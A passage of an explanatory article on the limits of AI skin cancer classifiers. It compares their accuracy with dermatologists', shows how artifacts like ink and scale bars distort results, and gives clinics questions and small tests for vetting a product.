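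*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs with 652 doctors. Luc Thomas, one of the study's leaders, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that earlier contests seemed unfair to the doctors because they did not resemble a real consultation. The new test's 1,117 cases therefore included rare tumours and pictures of uneven quality. Each case had a dermoscopic image, an ordinary photograph and the patient's history.

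One program was an older convolutional network. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a foundation model that its developers trained on more than two million skin images from 11 institutions, according to Monash University's *Giving doctors an AI-powered head start on skin cancer*. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives these results for choosing among nine diagnostic categories:

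| Reader | Correct |
|---|---|
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| Doctors with less than a year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All doctors | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with the dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| Doctors with more than ten years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |

PanDerm looks stronger when the task is only to tell benign from malignant lesions. With the dermoscopic image alone, it had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the doctors' consensus, and a specificity of 94 percent, compared with 65 percent. But its balanced accuracy was 0.82, and since this is the average of sensitivity and specificity, its sensitivity must have been about

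2 × 0.82 − 0.94 = 0.70

The AI missed roughly three in ten cancers, and the most experienced doctors had the highest sensitivity. McNulty (2026) reports in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* that many of the missed cancers seemed to be on the palms, soles or nails, possibly because public training collections contain few melanomas from these sites.

Adding photographs and patient data made PanDerm less accurate. Anriot and colleagues suspect this happened because the test photographs, taken from further away, differed too much from the close-ups used in training. If so, PanDerm's accuracy still depended on how doctors take pictures, even after training on two million images.

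The MelSim study, *Identifying melanoma among benign simulators* (Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues, 2025), tested a convolutional network and 27 dermatologists on 100 melanomas and 100 benign lesions that resemble melanoma. The network had a sensitivity of 90.0 percent and a specificity of 67.0 percent. The dermatologists, who also had close-up photographs and patient data, had a sensitivity of 90.1 percent and a specificity of 73.2 percent. When they saw the network's scores, their sensitivity rose to 91.4 percent, or about one more melanoma detected in every hundred, and their specificity stayed about the same.

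*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 prospective studies, including PROVE-AI. On average, the programs had a sensitivity of 80.9 percent and a specificity of 75.6 percent, compared with 78.6 and 75.3 percent for the dermatologists. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 16.4 to 100 percent, so these averages don't help a buyer judge any particular product. Nine of the 11 studies accepted only suspicious, pigmented or melanocytic lesions, so their results may not apply to all the lesions a doctor sees.

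A clinic would normally use a classifier to assist a doctor, but only one of the pooled studies gave sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists working with a program. In that study, which included 38 melanomas, dermatologists caught 91.9 percent of melanomas with the program and 84.2 percent without it. They correctly ruled out melanoma in 83.7 percent of the other lesions with the program and 72.1 percent without it.

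None of these studies appears to have tested whether the classifier used the background. Marchetti and colleagues do not report hiding or altering it, and the published summaries of the other two experiments mention no such test. The meta-analysis examined how the studies chose patients and confirmed diagnoses, but not which cues the classifiers used.

PROVE-AI came closest, because its researchers recorded whether the skin around each lesion was sun-damaged. ADAE cleared 33.3 percent of the non-melanomas on sun-damaged skin and 60.3 percent of those on other skin. It may have treated sun damage as a sign of melanoma, with some justification, since melanomas made up 16.9 percent of the lesions on sun-damaged skin and 8.2 percent of the rest. But the difference could also arise because sun-damaged skin has more sun spots and actinic keratoses, about nine in ten of which ADAE flagged. To separate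 the two explanations, researchers would have to change the surrounding skin without changing the lesion.

Image size may also give ADAE a more direct shortcut. Four of its 18 networks receive image size as an input, along with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's body site. Image size can differ between cameras and isn't a medical fact about the patient.

### Counting referrals and missed melanomas

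Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 lesions through a classifier, 20 of them melanomas, and refers every lesion that the classifier flags. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, the ink study, gives a specificity of 84.1 percent without ink and 45.8 percent with it. The number of unnecessary referrals would be

without ink: 980 × (1 − 0.841) = 156

with ink: 980 × (1 − 0.458) = 531

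The study was small, so these numbers are uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence intervals correspond to 100 to 235 referrals without ink and 439 to 620 with it. Without ink, about one in nine referred patients would have a melanoma, compared with one in 28 with ink. If only a tenth of the lesions had ink on them, there would be about 193 unnecessary referrals, 37 more than without ink, and that increase would be easy to overlook.

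Colour patches can make a classifier miss melanomas, although ink did not have this effect on that network. At the sensitivities Nauta and colleagues measured, a classifier would miss about 2 of the 20 melanomas without patches and 16 with a patch beside each one.

We can estimate the harm from a missing cue by assuming that the scores of benign lesions and melanomas form two bell-shaped curves of equal width. On that assumption, the cut-off in the results without ink is 1.00 standard deviation above the benign average and 1.72 below the melanoma average. The curves give an AUC of 0.97, close to the 0.969 that Winkler and colleagues measured. Ink raised the benign scores by about 1.10 standard deviations.

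Now imagine that a developer sets the cut-off at a surgical clinic where every lesion has ink on it, and gets the same sensitivity of 95.7 percent and specificity of 84.1 percent there. A screening clinic then uses the program on unmarked skin. Every score drops by 1.10, so

sensitivity = Φ(1.72 − 1.10) = 0.73

specificity = Φ(1.00 + 1.10) = 0.98

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The clinic would miss five melanomas instead of one.

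A lost benign cue works differently. Suppose that all the benign lesions in the developer's pictures had a cue that lowered their scores by 1.10, and none of the melanomas did. At a clinic without the cue, benign scores rise and melanoma scores stay the same. The table compares the two cases:

| At the new clinic | Melanomas missed, of 20 | Unnecessary referrals, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue lost | 1 | 156 |
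| Malignant cue lost | 5 | 17 |
| Benign cue lost | 1 | 531 |
| Benign cue lost, cut-off raised to reduce referrals | 5 | 156 |

The missed melanomas in the second row are the easiest to overlook. The AUC is still 0.97 because all the scores fell together, and the clinic has far fewer unnecessary referrals, so the program seems to be doing unusually well. In the third row, the false alarms are obvious, but if the staff raise the cut-off to get rid of them, they miss as many melanomas as in the second row.

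Real cues rarely appear on every lesion, so their effects would usually be smaller, but the Modena results suggest that the overall damage can still be considerable. In the same clinic of 1,000 lesions, the classifier would miss one melanoma and cause 194 unnecessary referrals based on the ISIC figures, compared with three and 485 based on the Modena figures.

### What is known about products on the market

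Approval for sale doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work reliably on images with ordinary artifacts. The network in the ink study was already an approved medical device in Europe. When Winkler and colleagues later tested the same product on pictures with added scale bars, four of the bars reduced its specificity to between 0 and 43.9 percent. At 0 percent, it classified every mole in the test as melanoma. Two bars also reduced the AUC significantly, one of them to 0.520, almost chance. Sensitivity did not change significantly. The product's usefulness in a clinic could therefore depend on which manufacturer's scale bar appears in the images.

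According to *Man, Machine, or Both?*, when the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI-based skin cancer detection device for primary care in 2024, it noted that there was little sensitivity data for Fitzpatrick types IV to VI and advised doctors to be cautious. The Fitzpatrick scale runs from type I, very fair skin that always burns, to type VI, the darkest. Cino and colleagues write that the agency has approved no algorithm for dermatology, which overlooks this authorisation. The device, DermaSensor, measures how skin scatters light rather than classifying photographs, so its authorisation doesn't show how a dermoscopic classifier handles ink or a new camera.

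Research on dermoscopic classifiers has the same gap. PROVE-AI included no lesions from patients with skin types V or VI and only three melanomas from patients with type IV. ADAE found all three, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity in these patients runs from 44 to 100 percent. By the same method, a classifier would have to find all of 73 melanomas for the lower limit to reach 95 percent. The study by Anriot and colleagues also underrepresented darker skin.

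### Questions to ask before using a classifier

| Question | Answer that should count as a failure |
|---|---|
| Which hospitals have tested it without having supplied images for training or for setting the cut-off? | None, or only a random split of the developer's own collection |
| What are its sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off the clinic will use? | Only an AUC, or a cut-off that the developer chose after seeing the test results |
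| Which benign lesions were in the test? | No separate figures for the kinds of lesion the clinic would use it on |
| How often does adding ink, gel or the clinic's own scale bar change the answer for the same lesion? | Nobody has tested it, or the answer changes for more than a few lesions in a hundred |
| Can any common object make a melanoma look benign? | Nobody has added such objects to pictures of melanomas, or sensitivity clearly falls when they do |
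| How many melanomas on dark skin, palms and soles did it see, and how many did it find? | A percentage without the number of melanomas, or no such melanomas |
| Does it reject pictures that are too blurred to judge? | It gives them an ordinary score |
| Which version did the studies test? | An older one, and nobody has repeated the tests since the update |

One of the studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues pooled tested DERM, a commercial program, at two clinics. The program changed during the study, so the study gives separate results for each version.

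If the seller has no answer about artifacts, the clinic can run a small test by photographing moles with its own dermatoscope before and after marking them with ink. In the ink study, ink changed the result for more than a third of the moles, so testing 20 moles would almost certainly reveal a problem of that size. If ink changes the result for only one mole in twenty, the clinic would need to test 59 moles to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one change (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). This test would not measure how many melanomas the classifier misses, and few clinics see enough melanomas to measure that quickly.

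The clinic can also run the classifier for a few months without showing anyone the scores and count how many lesions it flags. In the example above, the classifier should flag about 175 in 1,000 lesions. It would flag about 32 if a malignant cue were missing and about 550 if a benign cue were missing. A different mix of patients could cause a similar change, so the count alone does not identify the reason. But the clinic has the count before any pathology results, and a large difference from the expected number is a good reason not to rely on the scores until someone has explained it.
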